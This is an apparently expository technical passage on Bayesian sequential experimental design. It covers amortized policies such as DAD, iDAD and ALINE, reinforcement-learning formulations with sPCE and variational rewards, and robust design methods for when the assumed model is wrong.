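The first reason probably explains much of the result in the source search. *Implicit Deep Adaptive Design* (Ivanova, Foster and colleagues, 2021) repeated that search with ten measurements. The iterative method gained about 4.64 nats, no more than the 4.79 gained by choosing positions at random. An accurate one-step method ought to beat random choice, so the fault probably lies in the approximation. The iterative method approximated the posterior with a simple, single-peaked distribution, but the true posterior has several peaks because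 a distance reading gives no direction and exchanging the two sources changes nothing.

These comparisons therefore show that DAD outperforms the iterative methods people could run in 2021, but they do not isolate the value of planning ahead. The small search with two measurements is cleaner evidence of that value.

### Models without a likelihood formula

The original form of DAD requires a likelihood that can be evaluated, outcomes that are independent given θ, and continuous designs so that gradients exist.

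The first restriction excludes many scientific models. For example, an epidemic simulator can produce random outbreaks even when no one can write down the probability of a particular one. Ivanova and colleagues removed the first two restrictions with implicit DAD (iDAD), which requires only a program that can simulate outcomes and compute how they change with the design.

A second neural network, the *critic* U(h,θ), replaces the likelihoods in the sPCE formula. Its output should be high when the history h fits the value θ. One of the two objectives, InfoNCE, substitutes exp(U) for each likelihood. It is still a lower bound on total EIG for any critic, and it equals sPCE with the best possible critic. Training adjusts the policy and the critic together to raise this bound. If the critic is poor, the score can underestimate the information in a history, and the policy then learns from a misleading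 ranking of designs.

InfoNCE keeps the log(L+1) ceiling. The other objective, NWJ, does not:

$$\mathcal{L}_T^{\mathrm{NWJ}} = \mathbb{E}\big[U(h_T,\theta)\big] - e^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\exp U(h_T,\theta')\big]$$

Here θ is the value that produced the history and θ′ is an independent draw from the prior. NWJ can be tighter with a good critic, but the exponential makes its estimates vary more. With either objective, the trained critic approximates the ratio of posterior to prior, so the experimenter can also use it to estimate θ from the real data.

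In the ten-measurement source search, where the likelihood is available, iDAD gained at least 7.75 nats without using it. DAD gained at least 7.97 and the best fixed plan about 5.5. Both policies lost most of their advantage over the fixed plan when θ consisted of 20 numbers instead of four. The lower bounds were then 0.87 nats for iDAD, 0.94 for DAD and 0.80 for the fixed plan, because signal strength provides little information about direction in a space with many dimensions.

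Ivanova and colleagues also changed the architecture. For problems where the order of the experiments does not matter, they replaced the plain sum with *self-attention*, which compares the results with one another before combining them. This raised the lower bound from 7.14 to 7.75 nats. They used an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one item at a time, for problems where order matters.

Ivanova and colleagues needed the LSTM for an epidemic model in which the policy chooses five times at which to count the infected in a single outbreak. DAD cannot be used here because the counts depend on one another and the likelihood has no formula. iDAD scored 3.92 nats, compared with 3.75 for the best fixed plan and 2.67 for equally spaced times. The margin over the best fixed plan is small, and each figure depends on how well a critic was trained. Ivanova and colleagues argue that this dependence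 probably favours the fixed plans, because their critics are easier to train.

iDAD has a higher training cost. In a test about the timing of blood samples, DAD settled after about 5,000 updates and iDAD took longer, although the two ended with similar scores. It also still requires continuous designs.

### On-off designs

*Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* adapts the method to discrete designs. A *screening* experiment looks for the few factors that matter among many candidates, such as the nutrients in a culture medium, and each run sets every factor either high or low. The network outputs a number for each factor, the program adds random noise to it, and the sign of the result determines the setting. The program then computes gradients as if the setting had varied smoothly. Training by reward can also handle discrete designs, because it needs no derivative with respect to the design.

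The objective is again sPCE, but θ is now only the list of active factors. The program averages over effect sizes exactly, using a formula. θ leaves out the effect sizes because adapting to results can help only the search for the active factors. In the linear model that the method assumes, once these factors are known, the information an experiment provides about their effects depends on its settings and not on its results, so adapting cannot increase it.

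The benefit should then be greatest when there are too few runs to test every factor properly, and the simulation results are mostly consistent with this. With 16 runs and up to 16 candidate factors, the policy, the best fixed plan and a myopic method were statistically indistinguishable. With 26 candidates, 30% of the factors the policy picked out were false discoveries, compared with 38% for each of the other two methods. On the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and also penalizes missed factors, the policy reached 0.49, the fixed plan 0.45 and the myopic method 0.43. But with 15 candidates and only four runs, the policy scored 0.16, while a simple method that discards weak candidates in batches scored 0.29.

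Training also needed a penalty to keep the network's outputs small. Without it, the policy chose nearly the same settings in every run, and its F1 score on a separate test problem fell from 0.28 to 0.07.

### Experiments on a changing system

In many engineering experiments, the design is an input to a process that is already running. Strouwen and Micluṭa-Câmpeanu (2026), in *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments*, trained policies for processes described by differential equations. They simulated each run by solving the equations and computed gradients through the solver. Earlier inputs change the later state of the process, so the network must receive the results in order. In a test on drug dosing, removing information about the order lowered the score by 0.35 nats.

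Some unknowns in these processes, such as the noise level of a sensor, are not of interest in themselves. Strouwen and Micluṭa-Câmpeanu therefore modify sPCE so that its numerator averages the likelihood over these *nuisance* quantities while keeping the target quantities at their true values. The modified sPCE is still a lower bound, but on information about the targets alone.

The main test is a simulated bioreactor, a tank of growing microbes. Each hour for 14 hours, the policy sets how fast nutrient flows in, then receives a noisy measurement of how much is in the tank. The aim is to estimate two constants that govern growth. The adaptive policy scored 3.68 nats and the best fixed plan scored 3.45, and the policy's typical estimation errors were about 30% smaller. A fixed plan trained on sPCE, the policy's own objective, scored only 3.34, so this training did not find the fixed plan with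 the highest sPCE.

In 10 of 5,000 trials the adaptive policy failed badly. Misleading early measurements led it to stop the pump, so the microbes received no nutrient and the resulting estimates were poor. Strouwen and Micluṭa-Câmpeanu attribute these failures to insufficient training and report that training for longer removes them.

A variant of the bioreactor has a single unknown, how strongly excess nutrient slows growth. The trained policy begins with a burst of nutrient, which pushes the tank into the range where any slowing would be visible. It then times later feeding according to the response. The policy changes the state of the tank because this makes the measurements informative, even though the objective has no term for that state.

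The last test involves an electric motor that needs a new voltage every 10 milliseconds. The policy chooses each voltage in a median of 24 microseconds. A simpler method that recalculates the design at each step takes 7.4 milliseconds, and exceeds the 10-millisecond limit by the later steps. The policy also scored higher, 2.96 nats against 2.56, but the simpler method looked only one step ahead and treated its current best estimate as certain. Training the policy took hours of GPU time on a supercomputer.

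## Experimental design as reinforcement learning

The original version of DAD trains its network with derivatives, so it can't handle designs that are separate options, such as two different drugs, or simulators that provide no derivatives. Blau, Bonilla and colleagues (2022) point out in *Optimizing Sequential Experimental Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that DAD can also settle on a mediocre strategy without ever trying a very different and better one, because it tries only the designs its current network outputs and improves them in small steps.

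Reinforcement learning does not need derivatives of the simulator, because it learns from the rewards that follow each choice. Its algorithms also add randomness to the choices during training to search among strategies. Researchers call this *exploration*, and it is separate from gathering information about θ through experiments.

### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning problem as a *Markov decision process*. At each step, a policy receives a state and chooses an action. The process then produces a reward and a new state that depends only on the current state and action.

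The obvious translation makes the posterior the state, the design the action and the drop in entropy the reward. But the program would then have to compute a posterior after every simulated experiment. Blau and colleagues avoid this with a *hidden-parameter* decision process, in which the program draws an unobserved quantity at the start of each run and keeps it fixed until the end. Here that quantity is θ₀, the true value in the simulation. The process has four parts:

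- **State:** the latest outcome y_t, a summary B_t of the history, and a list C_t of L+1 numbers. B_t is the sum of the encoded results, as in DAD. C_t records how probable the history would be under θ₀ and under each of the L contrastive samples.
- **Action:** the next design. The policy receives only B_t and outputs a probability distribution over designs.
- **Transition:** the program draws an outcome from the likelihood under θ₀, adds its encoding to B_t, and multiplies each number in C_t by the likelihood of the outcome under the corresponding θ.
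- **Reward:** the amount by which the new outcome changes the sPCE score of the run.

Writing C_{t,ℓ} for the entries of C_t, the reward is

$$r_t = \log p(y_t \mid \theta_0, \xi_t) - \log \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} C_{t,\ell} + \log \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} C_{t-1,\ell}$$

When the program adds up the rewards, every intermediate sum cancels. The entries of C₀ are all one, so the first sum is L+1, and the total is

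$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = \log p(h_T \mid \theta_0, \pi) - \log \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} p(h_T \mid \theta_\ell, \pi) + \log(L+1)$$

sPCE is the expected total reward when later rewards count as much as earlier ones, so a policy that maximizes this reward also maximizes sPCE. In practice, researchers often discount later rewards slightly to keep training stable.

In the game with eight boxes, suppose the program compares the true box with one candidate in each of the other seven, and the policy asks the noisy question about boxes 1 to 4 twice. If the first answer is correct, the reward is log₂0.9 − log₂4 + log₂8, or 0.85 bits. If the second answer is then wrong, its reward is −0.85 bits. The total is zero because the two answers together do nothing to identify the box.

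The program could instead give the whole score as a single reward after the last experiment. Blau and colleagues prove that the expected total also equals sPCE in this case. But a learning algorithm then has to work out which of 30 designs were responsible for that reward, and this difficulty matters a good deal.

### What rewards gained over derivatives

Blau and colleagues trained policies with both reward schemes and compared them with DAD and with conventional one-step methods. The figures below are lower and upper bounds on total EIG, in nats.

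| Problem | Best one-step method | DAD | Reward at the end only | Reward at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sources, 30 measurements | 7.77–7.80 | 10.97–12.38 | 9.79–9.90 | 11.73–12.36 |
| Comparing baskets of goods, 10 questions | 9.55–24.40 | 10.77–13.37 | 12.13–15.64 | 13.97–17.79 |
| Predators and prey, 10 experiments | 4.52 | cannot be used | 4.38 | 4.46 |

In the source search, rewarding the policy at every step raised the lower bound on expected information gain by almost two nats over rewarding it only at the end. Reinforcement learning also has a higher lower bound than DAD, but their upper bounds are nearly equal, so either method could have the higher true value.

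The basket problem is stronger evidence. Each question shows a person two baskets of three goods each, and the person rates on a scale from 0 to 1 how much better one is than the other. Most pairs of baskets produce a rating at one end of the scale, so small changes to the baskets barely affect the information gained, and DAD has little gradient to train on. Its trained policies proposed baskets only from a narrow range near the middle of the design space. The policies trained by reinforcement learning used the whole space, and their lower bound on expected information gain exceeded DAD's upper bound.

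The third problem has discrete designs. The policy chooses how many prey animals to start with, then observes how many the predators eat in 24 hours. Here reinforcement learning gained no more information than the conventional methods. Blau and colleagues suggest that the network may have summarized the history poorly, or that planning ahead may have little value in this problem. But the policy chose a design in 1.5 milliseconds, while the best conventional method took 81 seconds.

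Blau and colleagues tested the method without derivatives by switching off the derivative calculation in the basket problem and training again. The results were almost identical, as expected, because the method never used the derivatives. The reward still requires the value of the likelihood, so this version cannot handle a simulator that produces outcomes without giving their probabilities.

### Rewards based on the movement of beliefs

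Shen and Huan (2021), in *Bayesian Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models*, had already trained a neural policy by reward, using the posterior itself. Their terminal reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the final posterior from the prior. Their stepwise reward, paid after each experiment, is the divergence of the new posterior from the previous one:

$$r_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\theta \mid h_t)\,\|\,p(\theta \mid h_{t-1})\big)$$

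They prove that the two schemes give every policy the same expected total, but the totals can differ in a single run, which doesn't happen with the stepwise reward that Blau and colleagues use. Asking the noisy question twice in the box game shows the difference.

| The two answers | Probability | Terminal reward | Sum of stepwise rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 0.82 | 0.90 bits | 0.63 bits |
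| Disagree | 0.18 | 0 bits | 1.27 bits |
| Average | | 0.74 bits | 0.74 bits |

When the answers disagree, beliefs move away from the prior and then back again. The stepwise scheme rewards both movements, even though the beliefs end where they started. The average rewards match only because the simulated answers agree and disagree exactly as often as the model predicts.

Shen and Huan used the terminal scheme, which requires one posterior per run instead of one per experiment. They computed each posterior on a grid with up to 50 points per unknown. Even the coarser grid they used in training, with 20 points per unknown, has 160,000 points when there are four unknowns, so the method cannot handle many more unknowns without another way to approximate the posterior.

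They trained two networks together, an arrangement called *actor-critic*. The actor is the policy, and the critic Q estimates the total reward still to come if the policy uses a given design now and continues as usual. (This critic has a different job from the one in iDAD, which judges how well a history fits a value of θ.) Writing ξ_t = π_φ(h_{t−1}) for the policy's choice, the direction of improvement is

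$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathcal{I}_T(\pi_\phi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\phi\, \pi_\phi(h_{t-1})\; \nabla_{\xi_t} Q(h_{t-1}, \xi_t)\big]$$

The second factor gives the direction in which to move the design to raise the critic's estimate. Computing it means differentiating the critic, which is a neural network, so the simulator can remain a black box. This form requires continuous designs.

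Explicit policies are also much faster than the dynamic programming that Huan and Marzouk used. On their small test with a known best reward of 0.78, both methods scored 0.775. Simulating 10,000 pairs of experiments took four seconds with the trained policy and 24,396 seconds with the older method, which runs a search to choose each design.

Shen and Huan again studied the vehicle that measures a chemical leak, this time on a square. In one version, the leak begins only after the first of two measurements, so the first cannot detect anything. The best places for the second are the corners, which the vehicle cannot reach from the centre in one move. The myopic rule leaves the vehicle where it is, because moving reduces the reward and yields no immediate information. The trained policy sends it towards a corner at once. Its average reward over 10,000 runs was 0.615, compared with 0.552 for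 the myopic rule, with standard errors below 0.01.

Another version has a leak from the start, a strengthening wind and no penalty for movement, so the reward is information gain alone. The trained policy gained 1.34 nats, compared with 1.26 for the best fixed plan and 1.18 for the myopic rule. This result shows an advantage in information itself, whereas the averages in Huan and Marzouk's test also included movement penalties. However, this problem was also small and simulated.

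### Scoring an inference network against the truth

Computing an exact posterior is often impossible, and many simulators provide no likelihood either. A neural network q can instead learn from simulated runs to estimate the posterior directly from a history. Shen, Dong and Huan (2023), in *Variational Sequential Optimal Experimental Design using Reinforcement Learning*, reward the policy according to how much probability this network gives to the true simulated value:

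$$r_T = \log \frac{q(\theta_0 \mid h_T)}{p(\theta_0)}$$

Researchers call such a reward *variational*, because the program adjusts an approximate distribution to bring it as close as possible to the exact one. With the exact posterior in place of q, the average reward would be the total EIG. With an approximation, it is

$$\mathbb{E}[r_T] = \mathcal{I}_T(\pi) - \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\theta \mid h_T)\,\|\,q(\theta \mid h_T)\big)\Big]$$

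The divergence is never negative, so the average reward never exceeds the total EIG and equals it only when q matches the final posterior. Overconfidence and underconfidence in the network both lower the average reward.

A different reward, the drop in the network's own entropy, measures how much more certain its estimate has become, but it lacks this protection. Suppose a noisy answer in the box game is right 90% of the time. The correct posterior then assigns probability 0.9 to the half of the boxes that the answer indicates, and the question's expected information gain is 0.53 bits. The table shows what each reward would be if the network assigned that half a different probability.

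| Probability given to the indicated half | Average reward for probability on the truth | Reward for the network's own drop in entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.20 bits | 0.03 bits |
| 0.9 (correct) | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.32 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 1 | −∞ | 1 bit |

Under the entropy reward, a network that treats every answer as certain receives a full bit, almost twice the question's true expected information gain. Under the log-probability reward, the same network loses more on the 10% of answers that are wrong than it gains on the rest. This penalizes overconfidence only on average, because an overconfident network can still score well in a single run if it is right.

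A policy trained to maximize the lower bound may not pick the most informative experiments. The policy affects both terms of the formula, so it can also raise its reward by favoring histories for which the inference network q approximates the posterior well. The more accurate q is overall, the less reward the policy can gain this way.

The policy can also receive a reward after each experiment, equal to the change in log q(θ₀). The intermediate estimates cancel in the sum, so their errors do not affect the bound, though Shen and colleagues report that accurate ones can improve training. Computing the reward requires simulated outcomes but no likelihood, and because it uses no contrastive samples, the log(L+1) ceiling does not apply. The same method can target a prediction instead of θ. If the goal is to forecast rainfall, for example, the network can estimate future rainfall, and the policy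 earns more reward the higher the probability q gives to the simulated rainfall.

### ALINE

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *ALINE*, put the policy and the inference network into a single transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Their abstract describes the reward as "self-estimated information gain", which might suggest the drop in the network's own entropy. The reward they define is the other one. For a chosen set S of unknowns, it is

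$$r_t = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\big[\log q(\theta_i \mid h_t) - \log q(\theta_i \mid h_{t-1})\big]$$

where the θ_i are the true values in the simulation. Huang and colleagues prove that the corresponding objective is a lower bound on the total EIG about those unknowns. ALINE's estimates therefore determine how large the reward is, but overconfidence does not pay on average. Early in training, while these estimates are still poor, the program chooses experiments at random and trains only the inference part.

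Huang and colleagues describe the training formula as maximizing the total reward over the whole run, but the published version credits each choice only with the reward from its own step. Taken literally, it would train a myopic policy, because the first choice would receive no credit for making the second more informative.

ALINE was compared with earlier methods using sPCE, which does not rely on ALINE's own estimates. In the source search, ALINE scored 8.91 nats, against 7.70 for Blau and colleagues' method and 7.33 for DAD. In the basket problem, it scored 14.37, slightly below the 14.60 of Blau and colleagues' method and well above DAD's 10.77. The same methods scored differently in Blau and colleagues' own source search, so these figures can be compared only with one another.

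On the source search, ALINE trained in 21 hours, compared with 63 for the earlier reinforcement learning method and seven for DAD. Huang and colleagues attribute the speedup over the earlier method to the absence of contrastive samples. ALINE took about 0.03 seconds to make each choice, which is slower than the smaller networks but fast enough for most live experiments.

A user can tell ALINE which unknowns matter without retraining it. Huang and colleagues tested this on a model of perception with four unknowns: the threshold at which a person detects a stimulus, the slope of the response, the guess rate, and the lapse rate, which is the rate of mistakes on easy stimuli. When the targets were the threshold and slope, ALINE chose stimuli near the estimated threshold. When the targets were the guess and lapse rates, it chose extreme stimuli that are easy to judge, because an error there is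 probably a lapse. Its estimates of the guess and lapse rates were much better than those of a standard method that targets all four unknowns at once, and about as good as those of a slower method designed to target a subset.

In another test, Huang and colleagues trained ALINE only on artificial curves to learn unknown curves from a few measurements. It then predicted three of four unfamiliar benchmark functions more accurately than the alternatives, but they caution that it may do worse on data unlike its training data. ALINE also estimates each unknown separately, chooses from a fixed list of candidate experiments and, like earlier policies, needs retraining when the prior changes.

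### Trained policies under changed conditions

Real experiments may differ from those in training, and the choice of learning algorithm could affect how well a policy performs when they do. Barlas and Salako (2025), in *Performance Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Sequential Experimental Design*, trained policies to find two sources and then tested them on problems with one to five sources. They used five algorithms, all with the stepwise sPCE reward. REDQ, the algorithm that Blau and colleagues used, combines the estimates of many critics. DroQ uses fewer critics and randomly switches off parts of them during training. SBR periodically resets the networks. SUNRISE trains several policies at once and favours actions with high optimistic estimates. The fifth combines SUNRISE with DroQ.

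| Sources in the test | Random positions | REDQ | SUNRISE | SUNRISE with DroQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.06 | 6.28 | 6.34 | 6.43 |
| 2, as in training | 7.44 | 11.69 | 11.84 | 11.77 |
| 3 | 8.82 | 11.88 | 12.13 | 12.14 |
| 4 | 9.73 | 11.51 | 11.85 | 11.83 |
| 5 | 10.35 | 11.10 | 11.45 | 11.45 |

The figures are sPCE scores in nats after 30 measurements. SUNRISE and the combined algorithm generally do best, but the differences between algorithms are at most about 0.5 nats. The number of sources has a much larger effect. SUNRISE beats random positions by 4.4 nats with two sources but by only 1.1 nats with five. Some of this decline may come from the ceiling on sPCE, which is 13.8 nats here and limits the highest scores most.

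In the basket problem, Barlas and Salako doubled one parameter of the response model after training. DroQ scored best before and after the change, though its score fell from 14.09 to 12.68. The score for random questions fell about as much, from 11.15 to 9.69, so DroQ kept its lead over random questions, and the new problem was probably harder for any method. No algorithm was best in both problems, and better results took longer to train. In the source search, REDQ took 13 hours, SUNRISE 21 and the combined algorithm 30.

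These tests measure whether a policy still chooses informative experiments when conditions change. The scores are calculated using the changed model, as if the analyst knew about the change. An analyst who still assumed two sources when there were five could draw wrong conclusions from the same measurements.

Another difficulty is the size of the unknown, which in a contaminant problem may be the concentration at every point of a region instead of a few numbers. Shen and Chen (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design in Infinite Dimensions*, trained a policy to place several sensors at a time for a problem of this kind. Solving the physical equations for every simulated run would take too long, so they used a neural network that predicts the solution and its derivatives about 100 times faster. The reward measures how much the posterior shrinks, using a Gaussian approximation.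 Reinforcement learning can train a policy without these derivatives, but this reward requires them to estimate the posterior's width. The policy outperformed random sensor placement and learned to look for the contaminant upstream.

### Rewards that exist only in simulation

In many applications of reinforcement learning, an agent receives rewards from the environment in which it acts and can keep learning there. The policies described above learn in simulated experiments, and their weights stay fixed when they choose designs for real ones. Both the sPCE reward and the reward for probability on the truth require θ₀, the true value of θ. This value is known in simulation because the simulator draws it, but nobody knows it in a real experiment, so neither reward can be computed there.

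Some rewards are exceptions to the rule because an experimenter could calculate them from real data. Shen and Huan's reward, the divergence between posteriors, depends only on the model and the results. A reward for accurate predictions could use real outcomes once someone had measured them. Shen and Huan nevertheless train only on simulated runs, unlike agents that receive curiosity rewards as they act. Shen and Huan add exploration noise only during training, so the finished policy always gives the same design for the same history.

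A policy with fixed weights still responds to results, because its input is the history of earlier experiments and their results. But training has already fixed how it responds to each history, so a disappointing result in one real experiment does not change its strategy for the next. Step-DAD, a method that Barlas and Salako discuss, instead refines the policy further during the real experiments, which requires computing power on site.

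With its weights fixed, the policy also keeps any preparatory steps it learned. In the leak problem, even with no one computing a reward, the trained policy would still send a real vehicle towards a corner before there was anything to measure, because such moves led to more informative measurements in the simulated runs.

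## When the assumed model of the experiment is wrong

A model is *misspecified* when no value of θ makes it match the process that produces the data. EIG averages over outcomes that the assumed model produces, and a policy's training reward comes from simulations of that same model, so neither calculation uses the real process. A policy can therefore score well throughout training and still choose experiments from which the experimenter learns nothing in the laboratory.

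### An instrument that tosses coins

In the earlier example with eight boxes, the experimenter asks whether the prize is in boxes 1 to 4. In her model, the instrument answers wrongly 10% of the time, so the EIG of one answer is 0.53 bits. But the instrument is broken and is equally likely to answer yes or no wherever the prize is, so the true information gain is 0.

Her beliefs can do worse than stand still. Write r(y|θ,ξ) for the real probability of an outcome. Averaging the log-ratio in the EIG formula over real outcomes, instead of those the model predicts, gives the average improvement in her beliefs:

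$$G(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)\,r(y \mid \theta, \xi)}\left[\log \frac{p(y \mid \theta, \xi)}{p(y \mid \xi)}\right]$$

G is the average change in the log-probability she gives to the truth, and it equals the EIG when the model is right. The broken instrument points to the correct half of the boxes half the time, which raises that log-probability by 0.85 bits, and to the wrong half otherwise, which lowers it by 2.32 bits. G is therefore −0.74 bits, which is worse than the 0 bits she would get by ignoring the instrument.

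She couldn't detect this from her own calculations, because her uncertainty falls from 3 bits to 2.47 after either answer, as predicted. If she asks the same question ten times, there is a 75% chance that she ends up at least 98.8% sure of one half of the boxes, and she is as likely to be wrong as right.

### Why optimization widens the gap

Suppose she also has a cruder instrument that works but gives wrong answers 20% of the time. The predicted gains from one answer are 0.53 bits for the broken instrument and 0.28 for the crude one, while the true gains are 0 and 0.28. She would use the working instrument half the time if she chose at random, but she will never use it if she maximizes EIG. Under the model, an answer with a 10% chance of error is more informative than an answer to the same question with a 20% chance, whatever she currently believes.

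The same thing happens less starkly in any large search. A wrong model predicts too much gain for some designs and too little for others, so the design with the highest predicted gain is likely to be one whose gain is overestimated. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* describes EIG as fragile because it can favour designs that look very informative under the model but turn out not to be.

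Noise in the estimate of the objective can mislead a search in a similar way, even if the model is right. In a regression test in that paper, an ordinary search on noisy estimates ended on average 0.28 below the best possible score. A method that spreads its choice over many designs, and is penalized for concentrating on a few, ended 0.02 below. More simulation can reduce this error but can't correct a wrong model, because the extra simulations come from the same model.

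Hedman, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) point out in *Step-DAD* that a policy with fixed weights depends on the model twice in training, once to simulate the histories and once to score them. If the model is wrong, the score may reward the wrong designs, and the real history may be unlike any in the training data. For example, ten answers from the broken instrument split five to five about 25% of the time, but only 0.15% of the time under the assumed model, so the network would have had almost no training on such a split. The conventional loop also uses the wrong model, but it at least searches for each design afresh, given the actual results so far.

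### Measuring where the model fits, and predicting elsewhere

A model can be wrong about the shape of a relationship even when every instrument works properly. Suppose the true response to a design ξ between −1 and 1 is ξ², and the experimenter fits a straight line. With ordinary Gaussian noise, maximising EIG leads her to measure at the two ends, since measurements there fix the slope and height of a line most precisely. The true response is 1 at both ends, so with enough data her fitted line is flat at 1, and its mean squared error over the whole range is 0.53. More data from the ends would not remove this error. Measurements spread evenly over the range would have given a flat line at 1/3, with an error of 0.09.

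Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, break such errors into parts. Let f* be the true response, f̄ the best approximation that the model allows, and f̂ the curve fitted to the data. Averaging over the designs at which someone will later want predictions, the error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f^*)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f - f^*)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - \bar f)^2\big] + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f - f^*)(\hat f - \bar f)\big]$$

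In the example the three terms are 0.09, 0.44 and 0. No choice of data can reduce the 0.09, which comes from using a line at all. The 0.44 comes from measuring only at the ends. The last term, which Tang and colleagues call *error amplification*, is positive if the fitted curve tends to miss the best approximation in the same direction as the best approximation misses the truth, and negative if the two errors tend to offset each other. It is zero for straight lines and other linear models, which is why earlier analyses of regression left it out.

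Their remedy multiplies the EIG of each candidate by two further factors:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi)\left(1 - \lambda\,\frac{\mathrm{MMD}(h \cup \{\xi\},\, d_{\text{test}})}{\mathrm{MMD}(h,\, d_{\text{test}})}\right)\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{|\hat f(\xi) - g(\xi)| - \tau}{\kappa}\right)$$

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance between two distributions. The middle factor favours designs that bring the collected data closer to d_test, the distribution of later uses. The last factor is meant to find places where the two errors add together, so that measuring there would remove the part of the error that data can remove. Because f̄ is unknown during the experiment, the program trains a stand-in, g, to fit the data while disagreeing with the current curve, f̂.

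The stand-in is a weak point because the distance between two curves does not show which side of them the truth is on. In the example, the fitted line and the best line are 2/3 apart everywhere, but their errors add up only in the middle of the range and offset each other near the ends.

Tang and colleagues tested the rule, called R-IDeA, on fitting a line to a quadratic curve, locating signal sources, and choosing when to take blood samples after a drug dose. When the model was wrong, R-IDeA had the lowest prediction error in all three. In the source problem, the errors of plain EIG and of the version without the last factor rose slightly as data accumulated. R-IDeA's data were the least representative of later use in the source and drug problems, so representativeness cannot explain its lead there. Error amplification could explain the lead, but not in the quadratic test, where the model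 is linear and the amplification term in the formula above is zero.

The rule requires information about where people will later want predictions, and it has settings that someone must choose by hand. It also doesn't change Bayes' rule, so an experimenter with a broken instrument would still become confident in the wrong boxes. Two of the same researchers took part in a separate comparison that was less favourable. In *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025) found R-IDeA's errors in a different drug problem so much higher than those of the other methods that they left R-IDeA's results off the plot.

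### Learning less from each result

Barlas and colleagues change both the choice of designs and the updating of beliefs. They replace the likelihood in Bayes' rule with a loss ℓ, which measures how badly a value of θ fits a result:

$$p_\omega(\theta \mid y, \xi) \propto p(\theta)\,\exp\big(-\omega\,\ell_\theta(\xi, y)\big)$$

The *learning rate* ω sets how far a result can move beliefs. With the simplest loss, the negative log-likelihood, the update raises the likelihood to the power ω, and ω = 1 gives the ordinary Bayes' rule. The table applies this update to one answer about boxes 1 to 4.

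| Learning rate ω | Belief in the half the answer indicates | Average gain if the instrument errs 10% of the time | Average gain if it tosses coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.53 bits | −0.74 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.43 bits | −0.21 bits |
| 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.22 bits | −0.03 bits |

A low learning rate limits the damage from a broken instrument, but it also slows learning from a good one. If an instrument's readings are purely random, lowering the learning rate doesn't make them informative.

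Barlas and colleagues define the *Gibbs expected information gain* to choose designs. Like EIG, it averages the divergence between the new posterior and the prior, but it weights each outcome by how well it fits under the chosen loss. An outcome that looks like contamination therefore has little influence on either the choice of design or the update. One of their losses, for measured quantities, explicitly gives a reading less weight the further it lies from the predicted value. The tolerance, which sets how far a reading can lie from the prediction before it loses much weight, has to shrink slowly. An earlier method shrank it as soon as the predictions became confident, and with so few data it discarded good readings.

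The tests covered a regression, a drug study, the basket comparisons and the source search, each with a correct model, with outliers, and with the wrong noise distribution. In the drug study, where an outlier could occur half the time, the loss that discounts distant readings often did best when the model was wrong, but ordinary EIG did better when the model was right. With outliers in the source search, the Gibbs objective also did better than choosing designs by EIG and then applying the robust update, which suggests that its designs were better. When only the noise distribution was wrong, the departure from the model was small and ordinary EIG performed well.

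The main difficulty is choosing the learning rate. Barlas and colleagues set it separately for each problem, at 1 for the regression because the prior was poor and at 0.2 for the drug study because outliers were likely. An experimenter who does not know what is wrong with the model cannot choose it this way. With the likelihood raised to the power 0.2, predictions in the drug study got worse as data came in when the model was wrong. The method also uses no trained policy and recalculates everything at each step. It addresses only outliers and wrong assumptions about noise, so it offers no particular protection when the assumed curve has the wrong shape.

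### A game against nature

*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* derives a similar update from a worst-case argument. The experimenter chooses a probability distribution over designs, then an opponent called nature chooses the real joint distribution of θ and y to make the experiments as uninformative as possible. If nature could choose freely, it would make the outcome independent of θ, as with the broken instrument, and every design would be uninformative. The game therefore requires the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the real distribution from the model, averaged over the chosen designs, to be at most ρ.

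With the budget expressed as a number α between 0 and 1, the value of a design in this game is a quantity known as Sibson's α-mutual information:

$$I_\alpha(\xi) = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha - 1}\,\log \mathbb{E}_{p(y \mid \xi)}\left[\left(\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\left[\left(\frac{p(y \mid \theta, \xi)}{p(y \mid \xi)}\right)^{\alpha}\right]\right)^{1/\alpha}\right]$$

As α approaches 1, the budget shrinks to zero and I_α becomes the ordinary EIG. As α approaches 0, I_α falls to zero for every design. At α = 0.5, the noisy four-box question has an I_α of 0.32 bits, compared with an EIG of 0.53 bits. For α close to 1, I_α is roughly the EIG minus a penalty proportional to the variance of the log-ratio, so it favours designs with steady gains over those with occasional large ones. The best update against this opponent raises the likelihood to the power α, as in the table above.

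The paper tests this on two small problems with exact solutions. In a regression whose real noise has heavier tails than the model assumes, the robust designs and updates lowered the typical error from 0.257 to 0.247 at best. Choosing good designs mattered far more, since random designs with ordinary updating had an error of 0.682. The robust methods helped more in a test that divides 100 people between two groups to estimate a success rate in each, where the real counts varied more than the model allowed. The error fell from 0.106 to 0.071, and the Gibbs objective reached 0.076 at the same α. At that setting, the maximin design put nobody in one of the groups, so the estimate of that group's success rate came only from the prior. This might be unacceptable if the purpose of the test is to compare the groups.

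The experimenter has to choose α before seeing data, based on how far they trust the model, and the designs can be too cautious if the worst case is unlikely. So far, the method handles only single experiments, not sequences.

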